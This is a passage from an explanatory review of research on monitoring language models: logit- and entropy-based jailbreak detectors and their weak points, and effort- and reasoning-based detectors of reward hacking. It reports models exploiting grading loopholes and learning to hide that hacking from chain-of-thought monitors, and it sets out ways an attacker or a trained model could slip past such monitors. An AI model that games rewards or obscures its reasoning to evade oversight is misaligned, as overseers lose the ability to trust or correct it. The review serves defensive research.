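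In a May 2026 study, Park and colleagues use real jailbreaks and track the margin between compliance words and refusal words as the model writes. They test whether this margin shows if an attempted jailbreak is succeeding, which is a narrower question than the one in the entropy study.

They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters against three kinds of attack. The first was GCG, the suffix search that perplexity filters were built to catch. The second was DeepInception, a template that wraps the request in nested stories. The third was a four-turn conversation in which the first three turns make the subject seem normal. They used the same 60 harmful requests for every combination of model and attack, for 720 attempts in all. The guard model Llama Guard classified 285 of these as successful.

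In failed attempts, the margin usually dropped below zero early, which means that refusal words had overtaken compliance words. In successful ones, the drop tended to come late or not at all. Park and colleagues record the time of the first drop:

t(cross) = the first step t ≥ 1 at which S(t) < 0

This crossing time separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.784. The average margin over the first five tokens scored 0.771, and the margin at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, scored 0.680. A search for stock refusal phrases scored 0.748, so the logits improved only slightly on it, although they allowed a classification within a few tokens.

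These figures pool twelve very different combinations. With GCG, the crossing time had an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama, where only five attempts succeeded, and 0.519 on Qwen, which is close to guessing. If each combination counts equally, the crossing time averages 0.679 and the phrase search 0.702. The pooled figure is probably higher because it also reflects how well a signal separates easily broken models from resistant ones. Errors in the labels also make these figures less reliable. Llama Guard agreed with human raters on 102 of the 132 replies that the raters found clear.

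Park and colleagues then turned the crossing time into a stopping rule. If the margin has not dropped below zero by the fifth token, the system halts the answer and gives a standard refusal instead. Overall attack success fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Successes without the rule (of 240) | Successes with the rule (of 240) |
| --- | --- | --- |
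| Nested stories | 139 | 8 |
| GCG suffix | 105 | 45 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 41 | 41 |

Of the 45 GCG attacks that still succeeded, 32 were on Mistral. The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks on the four models. In each case, the margin must have dropped below zero at least once in the first five tokens, which is enough to satisfy the rule, and the model still complied. Park and colleagues also tried counting a crossing only after two negative steps in a row, which raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.791. A stopping rule with that condition would halt more answers and might catch some of the multi-turn attacks, with more false alarms.

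On plain harmless questions, the rule caused no false halts. The rule stops any answer that doesn't lean towards refusal words in its first five tokens, so the helpful answers must all have leaned that way, though they had no obvious reason to. A negative margin therefore can't simply mean that the model is about to refuse. Park and colleagues observe that on harmless prompts the margin's sign mainly reflects the prompt's format.

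The rule halted 46.0% of the answers to harmless requests placed in the same wrappers as the attacks. Adding a condition on the margin at the end of the prompt cut this to 12.6%, but attack success then fell only to 22.5%. On Mistral the extra condition hardly helped, and the rule still halted 44.4% of the wrapped harmless requests. Few people put everyday questions into a jailbreak template, but many write fiction and role-play with chatbots, and the false-alarm rate for them could be anywhere between zero and 46%.

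Interfaces that return only the most probable tokens are of little use for computing the margin. In a simulation that used only Llama's top 20 tokens, those tokens included just 2% to 3% of the refusal words, and the resulting margin had the same sign as the true margin 52% to 58% of the time.

### Do plain harmful requests stand in for jailbreaks?

Testing monitors on plain harmful requests has some merit, because these requests are easy to collect and label, and most jailbreaks contain one. A monitor that recognised the request itself might also recognise it inside a jailbreak.

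Models already refuse many plain requests, so operators need a monitor mainly for the disguised ones. The disguise can also change the signal more than the harm does. Park and colleagues report that on Llama, the average margin at the end of the prompt was 0.62 for harmful requests with a GCG suffix and 4.43 for the same requests inside nested stories. Replacing the harmful request in the story with a harmless one raised the margin by less, from 4.43 to 6.50. On Mistral, the same replacement raised it only from 3.04 to 3.10, so the story left almost no difference between harmful and harmless requests for a monitor to detect.

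The probes in *Before the Last Token* similarly caught plain harmful requests but missed many of them inside jailbreak templates. A good score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch jailbreaks. A poor score doesn't prove that it will miss them either, since perplexity filters let plain requests through but still catch GCG strings.

The entropy study is also limited because its Llama and Gemma models are base versions, which have not gone through refusal training, and it did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer. It shows that entropy trends can be used to distinguish some collections of requests, but leaves the case where a jailbreak overcomes a safety-trained model's refusal to future work.

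### Acting on entropy instead of raising an alarm

The other two systems change what the model does next, so their results depend on the quality of both the signal and the intervention.

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeRemind, a method for models that reason before they answer. Whenever the model finishes a paragraph of reasoning, SafeRemind computes the entropy of the next token. If the entropy is below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a fixed passage that asks whether the request might be harmful, and the model continues from there. By default, it inserts the passage at most once per answer.

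Kim and colleagues intervene when entropy is low, that is, when the model is sure of its next word. They based this choice on 87 reasoning traces from a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Entropy averaged 1.30 just before paragraphs in which the model questioned the request on its own, compared with 1.45 before harmful paragraphs and 1.48 before safe ones. They interpret a drop in entropy as the moment when the model commits to a line of reasoning, and so as the right time for a reminder.

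A simpler explanation for low entropy before a question may be that the model was about to write a stock opening such as "Wait", since the entropy is that of the next token only. Entropy was also almost equal before harmful and safe paragraphs, so it apparently did not show whether the next paragraph would be harmful.

SafeRemind did make the model much safer. Llama Guard rated 90% of its responses to 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests as safe, up from 53%. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell only from 88.4% to 86.2%. To find out how much the entropy trigger contributed, Kim and colleagues also tried other moments for the reminder. They measured unnecessary refusals on 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous:

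| When the reminder enters the reasoning | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 53% | 4.4% |
| When entropy is below 0.5 | 90% | 19.2% |
| When entropy is above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% |
| Always | 100% | 31.6% |

Reversing the trigger did not change the safety score, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reminder. The low-entropy trigger, the part of the design that reads a decoding signal, may still help modestly by reducing refusals of harmless requests from 61 to 48.

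Kim and colleagues also tested SafeRemind on four kinds of jailbreak, and 88% to 97% of the responses were safe. However, the attacks were surprisingly weak, and three of the four were less effective than plain requests. Without any defence, the model responded safely to 53% of plain requests, 57% of those with a GCG suffix, 62% of those in nested stories and 68% of those from PAIR, which uses one language model to rewrite prompts to break another. Only AutoDAN made the model less safe, at 44%. The GCG strings may have been less effective because the team searched for them on a 16-bit version of the model and generated the answers on a 4-bit one.

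*TERM*, from November 2026, uses the entropy of the model's attention instead of next-token entropy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the average attention entropy over the last tokens of the prompt, at one chosen layer. This is the baseline.
2. At each step of the answer, compute the same average over the most recent tokens, then subtract the baseline and a small allowance. Call the result Δ(t).
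3. Divide Δ(t) by a running estimate of its usual size, and convert the ratio into an activation η(t) between 0 and 1.
4. Add the activation to a running score: C(t) = ρ C(t−1) + (1−ρ) η(t), where ρ sets how long past activations count.
5. Multiply what the layer adds to the model's internal state by ω(t) = 1 − β C(t), with a lower limit of −1.

Suppose ρ is 0.9, β is 2.5 and the activation stays at 0.8. After one token, C is 0.08 and ω is 0.8, so the layer contributes a little less than usual. After ten tokens, C is 0.52 and ω is −0.3, so the layer's contribution has changed sign.

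As a side effect, the third step makes the system respond mainly to whether attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt, and much less to by how much. If Δ(t) settles at a positive value d, the running estimate of its size also settles at d, so the ratio approaches 1 unless d is tiny.

On seven fixed collections of jailbreaks, the share blocked rose from 38% to 97% on Llama 3.1, from 41% to 98% on Qwen2.5 and from 30% to 89% on Gemma 2. Unnecessary refusals fell on all three models. The gains on some newer models were much smaller. Qwen3-8B went from 66.7% to 68.4%, and Qwen3-32B from 80.0% to 84.6%.

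The entropy signal clearly contributes to this defence. When the team removed the prompt baseline on Llama 3.1, the system still blocked 94% of attacks, but it refused 78% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Removing the running score had a similar effect. When the team kept the signal but never let ω go below zero, the model blocked only 42% of attacks, barely more than with no defence. So the defence depends on reversing the layer's contribution, and the entropy signal keeps that reversal from spoiling ordinary answers.

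*TERM* also reports AUROCs close to 1.0 for attention entropy at some layers. These scores come from comparing plain harmful requests with school maths problems, which differ in almost every way. The comparison helped the team choose a layer, but it is not evidence that attention entropy can distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless request on the same subject.

### Why a confident error leaves no drift

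None of these monitors compares surprisal with entropy, although that seems a natural thing to do. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so a persistent gap between the two might be a sign of trouble. For the token x(t) that appears at step t, the gap is

d(t) = log p(x(t)) + H(t)

This is the entropy minus the surprisal. A detector could add up these gaps with CUSUM, the running total used by the conversation monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions*, and raise an alarm when the sum drifts too far. Papers from July 2026 that apply CUSUM to language models point out a blind spot. They concern reasoning quality rather than attacks, but the algebra covers any text a model samples from its own probabilities.

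If the system draws x(t) from p, each token v turns up with probability p(v). The average gap is then

E[d(t)] = Σ p(v) log p(v) + H(t) = −H(t) + H(t) = 0

In the earlier example with next-token probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the gap is 0.94 − 0.36 = +0.58 if the most likely token comes up and 0.94 − 2.30 = −1.36 if any other does. Since 0.7 × 0.58 and 0.3 × 1.36 are both about 0.41, the positive and negative gaps cancel on average.

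This calculation does not depend on which token is correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 to the wrong year for an event and 0.02 to the right one. The entropy is 0.098. The gap is +0.08 when the model writes the wrong year and −3.81 when it writes the right one, and the average, weighted by probability, is zero. The numbers would be the same if the model were equally sure of the right year. A confident error therefore produces no drift for a CUSUM detector to pick up. The running total still rises by chance at times, on good answers as much as on bad ones, so designers usually subtract a small allowance at each step, and a confident error produces no drift to offset that allowance.

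The same is true of a jailbroken model that confidently writes harmful instructions, because the average gap is zero for every context, including one that an attacker wrote. An attacker would not need to manipulate anything to get past such a detector.

The result holds only for text that the system samples from the same probabilities it uses to compute the gap, so it does not apply to prompts, which a person or a program writes. If a garbled suffix contains a token with a probability of 0.0001 at a point where the entropy is 3, the surprisal is 9.2 and the gap is −6.2. Several such tokens in a row produce a strong drift, so the comparison can work on inputs for much the same reason as a perplexity filter does.

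Greedy decoding also breaks the result, but in a less useful way. The surprisal of the most probable token is never greater than the entropy, so always picking that token means the gap is never negative. In the example with four tokens, it would be +0.58 at every step. This drift comes from the operator's settings and appears whether the answer is right or wrong, harmful or harmless. It can mislead anyone who tests such a detector, because researchers often use greedy decoding to make their results repeatable, as both Park and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did.

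The four monitors don't have this blind spot. Entropy can rise or fall even when the gap averages zero, and the compliance–refusal margin depends on which words the model assigns high probability, not just on how high that probability is. But the example of the two years also shows a limit of any confidence measure. If a model is as confident when it complies with a harmful request as when it answers a harmless one, its next-token entropy will be equally low in both cases.

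### Who could move these signals?

Someone who can influence a model's training can change its uncertainty without changing its answers. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues poisoned the training of several models so that a trigger in the input changed their output probabilities but not their top answer. An operator who checked only the answers would have missed the change, and a monitor that read the probabilities would have received values the attacker chose. An ordinary user can't do this, but someone who publishes an altered copy of an open model could.

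A July 2025 study changed the confidence that models stated in words by altering only their inputs. This is a reason to distrust a monitor that relies on stated confidence. It is only indirect evidence about entropy or logits, because a model can write that it is 90% sure whatever its probabilities are. Neither study targeted a safety monitor.

There is more direct evidence that attackers can manipulate the compliance–refusal margin. Park and colleagues took the measure from earlier work by Li and Liu, who used it to construct jailbreaks, so a user's text can evidently shift it. But Li and Liu were pushing the model towards compliance, and the stopping rule treats an early lean towards compliance as suspicious. To get past the rule, an attacker needs a prompt that makes the margin dip early and still produces the harmful answer. The 41 multi-turn successes show that such prompts exist, and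 they came from an attack that wasn't designed to evade the rule.

None of this replaces a test in which the attacker knows the monitor and tries to beat it. No such test appears in the evidence for any of the four:

| Monitor | Attacks in the evaluation | Test with an adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy trend (*What Intermediate Layers Know*) | None, only plain harmful requests | Not run, listed as future work |
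| Compliance–refusal margin (Park and colleagues) | GCG, nested stories, multi-turn conversations | Not run, outside the stated threat model |
| SafeRemind (Kim and colleagues) | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and nested stories, with no adaptation to SafeRemind | Not run |
| Attention entropy (*TERM*) | Seven fixed collections | Not run, left to future work along with multi-turn attacks |

A monitor that nobody has attacked in this way may still be robust. Similar detectors have fared poorly, and attackers cut the detection rate of the logit detector for images from a claimed 71% to zero. But images are easier to adjust than text, and some of these four signals would be harder to control than others.

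The entropy trend looks the most vulnerable to manipulation, because it depends only on the prompt. Much as with a perplexity filter, an attacker has to keep the score normal without making the jailbreak fail.

The margin and the attention entropy should be harder to control, since they depend on the model's answer. However, the stopping rule uses only five tokens, and the baseline for attention entropy comes from the end of the prompt, part of which the user writes. An attacker might therefore be able to influence the baseline against which the system judges the answer.

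SafeRemind's reminder worked equally well at high and low entropy, so an attacker would probably do better to look for prompts that elicit harmful answers despite the reminder than to manipulate the entropy that triggers it. A test that only checked whether someone could keep the entropy above 0.5 would miss such prompts.

Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the entropy values, so a tiny change in those values usually leaves τ unchanged. A gradient-based search may therefore stall, as happened with the image defences of 2018. A fair test of the entropy trend would use a smooth approximation of τ during the search, or a method that needs no gradients, and then check the resulting prompts against the real score.

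## Does reasoning length reveal whether a model took a shortcut?

Reasoning length is a poor guide to whether a model took a shortcut, because a model can settle on an answer early and keep writing. The point at which it settles is more informative, and researchers can estimate it by cutting the reasoning off partway and forcing an answer. This works fairly well on models that weren't trained against the measure. But in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained models with penalties based on such measures. The typical score fell to zero both in a model that cheated 9% of the time and in one that cheated 94% of the time.

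A shortcut here is a kind of reward hacking, such as copying an answer that has leaked into the prompt. Most of the pressure on reasoning length as a signal comes from training rather than from an outside attacker.

### Why length is tempting, and why it misleads

Taking a shortcut should require less reasoning than solving the problem, and models do tend to write more on harder problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) measured difficulty by how often models got a problem wrong, and found that both reasoning and non-reasoning models used more tokens on harder problems in all its datasets.

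But this is a trend over many problems, and a monitor has to judge single answers. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of steps A* needs gave them an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. On mazes like those in the training data, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed the difficulty. On mazes with a different kind of layout, the relationship disappeared. On the easiest test, 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only five and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how unfamiliar a problem is more than how hard it is. A maze solver is very different from a chatbot, but the result is a reason to be wary of treating token counts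 as a measure of work.

Large models also write a lot of unnecessary reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through the reasoning. On MMLU, a test that mostly asks for recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before it could be inferred from the text. On harder graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable more gradually. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

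Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which a model's confidence in its answer jumps. In one test on competition maths, altering a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning up to that sentence changed the answer in 39% of runs, while altering a fifth of the numbers after it changed the answer in 5%. The later text was full of hedging and rechecking, so a reader would have mistaken it for real deliberation.

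A model that copies a leaked answer can therefore write as much as one that works the answer out. Length also doesn't reveal whether a model is concealing a hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared responses that openly admitted this influence with responses that mentioned it only in the reasoning. Their lengths differed so little that picking the longer of two responses would identify the type correctly about 53% of the time.

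Outsiders can also change how long a model reasons. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes inputs that make models reason far longer than a problem needs and others that cut the reasoning short.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, proposed a way to measure effort that does not depend on how much a model writes. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), works as follows:

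1. Take a finished response and cut its reasoning at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of the text.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning and force the model to answer at once. For maths problems, they sampled five answers per cut.
3. Score these answers with the same reward that the model was trained on, and average them.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

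In symbols, if r(f) is the expected reward when the model answers after a share f of its reasoning, then

TRACE score = ∫ r(f) df, from f = 0 to f = 1

Suppose that two models each write 400 tokens of reasoning and both end with the correct answer. One works through the problem, and the other copies an answer from the prompt. These are invented rewards for their forced answers:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
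| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| Copying model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The area is the average of four interval values, each of which is the mean of the rewards at the interval's two ends. For the honest model, these values are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The copying model has the same final answers and token counts, but its area is nearly three times as large.

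An operator also needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues use the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning, assuming it has not yet learned to cheat. They classify a response from the trained model as a hack if it scores above that average.

### What TRACE caught

Wang and colleagues built loopholes into maths and coding problems and trained models until they exploited them:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grading |
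| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | The correct answer appears as the problem's ID number | Any negative number counts as correct |
| Code | The prompt contains the solution and an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the keyword "else" passes |

They identified hacks by changing the loophole. A response counted as a hack if it was correct when the prompt contained the real answer but wrong when the prompt contained a false one. For the grading loopholes, they regraded the response with a proper grader.

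Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it looked like cheating. They scored each method by F1, which gives equal weight to the share of hacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct. In maths, they report a gain of over 65% against their strongest text monitor, which had 72 billion parameters. In code, the gain was over 30% against a monitor with 32 billion. The text monitors were much larger than most of the models they judged.

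The text monitors struggled because the reasoning looked normal. With the negative-number loophole, for example, a model could solve the problem normally and add a minus sign at the end. TRACE exposed this because the model's answers were already negative when it was forced to answer early in its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, the model wrote the calculation out, and the largest text monitor could catch the shortcut. TRACE is therefore most useful when a shortcut is too simple to show up in the text.

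Raw length did not reveal whether a model took a shortcut. During training, reasoning length changed in similar ways in the model that learned to cheat and in one trained without the loophole, while the TRACE score rose sharply only in the model that cheated. The exception was the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning. The team left this case out because TRACE had no reasoning to cut, but a simple token count would have flagged it.

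TRACE can also help developers find loopholes they don't know about. In one test, about a quarter of the maths problems had leaked answers. Wang and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by TRACE score alone, then asked a language model to describe how the groups differed. It identified the ID numbers as the loophole.

### False alarms and a harder test

The score depends on how early the model settles on an answer relative to the total length of its reasoning, so a model that checks its work looks more suspicious. Suppose an honest model finds the answer after 300 tokens, which raises its reward from 0 to 1, and then writes 100 more. Its score is 0.25. If it spends another 300 tokens checking the answer, the score rises to 0.57, though it did the same work to find the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring how much the score has risen on clean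 problems, then adjusting the threshold.

They mention other weaknesses. The threshold will be too high if the original model already cheats. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess correctly without reasoning, so early answers earn a reward even without a planted loophole.

TRACE did less well in a later comparison. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested it while models were still learning to cheat. TRACE's F1 was about 60% on code and on multiple-choice logic problems, and at most 53% early in maths training. The paper's own method reached about 80% on code and logic, but it needs somebody to inspect a few example responses. One of the paper's authors had also worked on TRACE, so hostility to the older method is unlikely to explain its low scores.

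An F1 of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test responses are hacks. If half are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 67%. If one in ten is a hack, flagging everything gives 18%, and 60% would be a large improvement. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the share of hacks.

### Doing without the reward

TRACE needs a reward for every forced answer. Developers have one during training, but often not when the model is in use. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, replace it with the model's own final answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens, force five answers at each cut, and compute

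c(t) = share of forced answers after t tokens that match the model's final answer

The latency is the share of the reasoning the model has written when c(t) first reaches 0.8, meaning four of the five answers match. A low latency means the model settled on an answer early. Latency doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Shen and colleagues tested this by running a three-billion-parameter model on 50 school maths problems, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. Median latency was 73% without the hint and 3% with it, and latency separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878. The AUROC rose to 0.931 in the 40 pairs where the model was right both times, so the difference in latency was not just due to wrong answers. A measure of whether the model visibly backed away from earlier answers,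 which they had originally expected to indicate honest reasoning, did no better than guessing.

The hint stayed in the prompt when the model was forced to answer early, so the model could repeat it even if it would otherwise have worked through the problem. The experiment therefore shows that the measure can detect an available shortcut, but not that it can detect whether the model used it. The evidence for TRACE is stronger on this point, because the models trained without loopholes saw the same leaked answers and still needed most of their reasoning to get the reward. However, those leaks were disguised, which made them easier to overlook.

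Without the reward, the method also misses some shortcuts. With the negative-number loophole, a model may commit immediately to a negative answer but reach the exact number only at the end. TRACE would give every negative guess along the way full reward. Self-commitment latency would find few matches with the final number and probably classify the response as honest.

Honest models also differ in when they settle on an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that one of Google's Gemma models typically settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the test, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They left out problems that the models could answer without reasoning, so easy questions don't explain the early figures. A monitor that flagged any response that settled before 30% would flag a typical Gemma response and pass a typical one from gpt-oss-20b, though neither cheated. Models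 also settle early on easy problems, with or without a hint. Shen and colleagues therefore treat settling early as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of a shortcut.

Both measures take more compute than counting tokens. For 300 tokens of reasoning, self-commitment latency requires about ten cuts and 50 extra answers. The answers are short, but Shen and colleagues consider the method too compute-intensive for monitoring live traffic and recommend it for audits.

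### Turning the score into a penalty

If cheating models settle on an answer early, developers could penalise early settling during training. Wang and colleagues predicted that this would produce hacks with low TRACE scores, but they did not test it.

Zhou and Tao ran the experiment with self-commitment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on simple Python problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. The model's reward depended on passing the visible test. The main loophole was to write a program that just returns that test's expected output. Zhou and Tao count a response as a hack if it passes the visible test but fails at least one hidden test.

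They first tried four monitors on 256 saved responses, half of them hacks:

| Monitor | What it reads | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation probe | The network's internal state at one layer | 0.775 |
| Five-cut score | Area under the self-commitment curve, from cuts between 10% and 90% | 0.751 |
| Single-cut score | Self-commitment after 25% of the reasoning | 0.732 |
| Language-model judge | The problem, the reasoning and the program | 0.505 |

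The judge did no better than guessing, so they dropped it. They used each of the other three as a penalty in three training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. These are the results for the two effort-based penalties after 120 training steps, with an earlier run without a monitor for comparison:

| Penalty | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests | Average reasoning length, in characters |
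| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-cut, run 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% | 365 |
| Five-cut, run 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% | 525 |
| Five-cut, run 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% | 423 |
| Single-cut, run 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% | 548 |
| Single-cut, run 2 | 0 | 13% | 30% | 513 |
| Single-cut, run 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% | 419 |
| None | 1.0 | 98% | 0% | 576 |

Nearly all the remaining responses failed the visible test. A developer who looked only at the median score would have thought all six penalised runs had succeeded. In the runs that ended in near-constant hacking, the models had learned to settle on the exploit only after the points the monitor measured.

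The averages are no more useful than the medians. The average score for the five-cut penalty was between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. The average for the single-cut penalty was lowest in the run with the most hacks, at 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two. Raw length is no more useful, because the ranges overlap and the shortest reasoning came from a run with few hacks. The training also penalised reasoning of fewer than 200 characters, so this was not a fair test of very short reasoning.

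The three runs with few hacks contain honest work. Of the responses that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3% in the runs with mostly hacks. Zhou and Tao reviewed 90 programs from these three runs that failed the visible test and judged 88 to be real attempts with mistakes. The penalties may have helped in some runs. All three runs with few hacks were among the six with an effort-based penalty, and none were among the three with the probe, but chance would produce that pattern about one time in four even if the penalties made no difference.

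### A probe in the wrong place

The activation probe failed for a different reason. Its score was almost exactly zero from the first recorded step, before training could have taught the model to evade it. All three of its runs ended with 95% to 97% hacks.

In the offline test, the probe read the network's state at the end of the program. During training, the software first added a short fixed exchange about whether the response was truthful, and the probe read the state at the end of that exchange. There it gave everything a score of about one in a billion, so the penalty was effectively zero and these runs were close to having no monitor.

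This result therefore provides little evidence about whether an activation probe can work as a penalty, but it does show that an offline score applies only to the exact setup used to measure it. A developer can catch such a mistake before training by running known hacks and known honest responses through the real training code and checking that the scores differ.

After training, Zhou and Tao also applied the probe to the finished models at the correct position. The average score was 0.25 for one run with 88% hacks and 0.54 for one with 16% hacks, so the probe would have misled a developer about these two runs even at that position.

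### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment used one model with eight billion parameters, one type of problem and three seeds per monitor. It shows that a score of zero can accompany either outcome, but it is too small to show how often each happens or which penalty is better. Hacking was also already known to be common under the training settings Zhou and Tao chose, which held the model only loosely to its original behaviour.

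The penalty made a zero score easy to reach. The training program generated eight responses to each problem and compared their scores:

penalty = max(0, (score − group average) / group standard deviation)

If seven responses score 0 and one scores 0.8, the average is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.26 and the penalty on the eighth is about 2.6. If the eighth scores only 0.08, its penalty is still about 2.6, because the average and standard deviation shrink too. If all eight score 1, none is penalised. So the penalty always favours settling later than the other responses, with no fixed level that counts as late enough. A penalty with a fixed target might have led to different scores. However, as Zhou and Tao point out, this design explains why the scores fell to zero but not why the same score occurred with both few hacks and many.

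The offline results may also overstate how well the effort-based scores perform. A forced answer counted as a match only if it was identical to the final program apart from spacing. Hacks are short, and a short program is easier to reproduce exactly than a longer one that can be written in many ways. The typical program had 9 to 18 tokens in the runs that mostly hacked and 20 to 31 in the others. The AUROC of 0.75 may therefore partly reflect program length rather than how early the model settled on its program. Comparing what the programs do, instead of their text, would remove this problem.

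Zhou and Tao kept the effort scores only from the end of training, so they can't say whether the scores fell before, as or after the hacking took over. A developer watching a live run would want to know that.

### Auditing and rewarding

An effort score is much better evidence when developers use it only to audit a finished model. Training has not favoured low scores in that case, so there is no particular reason to expect the link between settling early and cheating to have changed. Putting the same score into the reward can break that link by encouraging the obfuscation described earlier. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) similarly found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty.

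In the offline test, the five-cut score averaged 0.93 for hacks and 0.56 for honest responses. At those averages, a model with 10% hacks would score about 0.60 and one with 90% hacks about 0.89, a gap that a few hundred responses would easily reveal. But in the runs trained against the score, the average was below 0.02 whether 16% or 94% of responses were hacks.

Even in an audit, the score is more reliable for judging a model than for judging a single response. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned to cheat can collect as many responses as needed and average their scores, which makes up for much of the signal's weakness, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

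A developer who includes an effort score in the reward also needs to check behaviour with a separate measure that is not part of the reward. Hidden tests served as this check for Zhou and Tao and immediately separated the runs. But many tasks have no hidden tests, and those are the tasks where an effort score is most attractive. For them, it is safer to leave the score out of the reward and use it only for auditing.

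If a developer retrains until a model passes, audits also put some selection pressure on the score. That pressure is far weaker than a penalty at every training step, because each audit accepts or rejects a whole model and the training program never receives the score.

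## What happens to readable reasoning when training penalises what a monitor sees?

If training penalises reasoning that a monitor flags, a model can learn to leave out that reasoning and keep the behaviour. One model trained this way exploited a loophole on 86% of its problems, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 1.4% of those cases. Effort scores failed in a similar way when used as penalties, but operators lose more when readable reasoning becomes uninformative, because it can contain much more information than a score. A flawed reward for the answer can also leave the reasoning uninformative, even if nobody penalises the reasoning. Further training can repair some of the damage.

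### What a monitor can learn from the text

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that receives the prompt, the reasoning and a description of what to look for, and returns a verdict or a score. For a coding task, it might judge whether the reasoning works towards a general solution or only towards passing the tests.

Perplexity, entropy and length each reduce a text to a few numbers, and very different texts can share the same numbers. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens that work through a problem, and another 200 that plan to return whatever value the test expects. The two passages may be equally predictable, but a monitor that reads them can tell them apart. It can also detect cheating that nobody anticipated, provided the model writes about it. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest looking for an intent to misbehave in a model's reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight*, which draws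 on 25 expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor (2026) calls reasoning the most informative monitoring signal at present.

### Penalising flagged reasoning

Baker and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in coding environments where a model could pass the tests without solving the task. They found that monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning, but that training against a monitor can hide the unwanted behaviour without removing it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a similar environment and tracked what happened during training.

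The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model simple Python problems, each with two visible tests and one hidden test. The reward depended only on the visible tests, so the model could earn it by solving the problem or by writing code that worked only on those tests. They first trained the model briefly on examples of such hacks to make sure it would try both. A copy of the model without this training served as the monitor. In some runs, the model also earned a reward when the monitor judged its reasoning honest.

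The model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, so a developer who stopped there would have considered the method a success. The model then learned to write reasoning that got past the monitor, and it went back to hacking.

Anwar and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tasks. One was maths with the negative-number loophole described earlier. In the other, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if the statement was trivial. Adding the monitor to the reward slowed the growth of hacking on both, but it also made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks.

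In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how little evidence of hacking can remain in a model's reasoning. They used a checkpoint that hacked on 86.3% of problems, taken from a Python training run whose reward included the monitor. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other answers, so the model's reasoning looked slightly less suspicious when it hacked than when it didn't. They chose this checkpoint because it hacked often and concealed the hacking, so it is an extreme case.

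Hiding the evidence was probably easy because these hacks need little reasoning. A model can return a value it has seen in a test without first writing that it will.

### Which rewards on reasoning are dangerous

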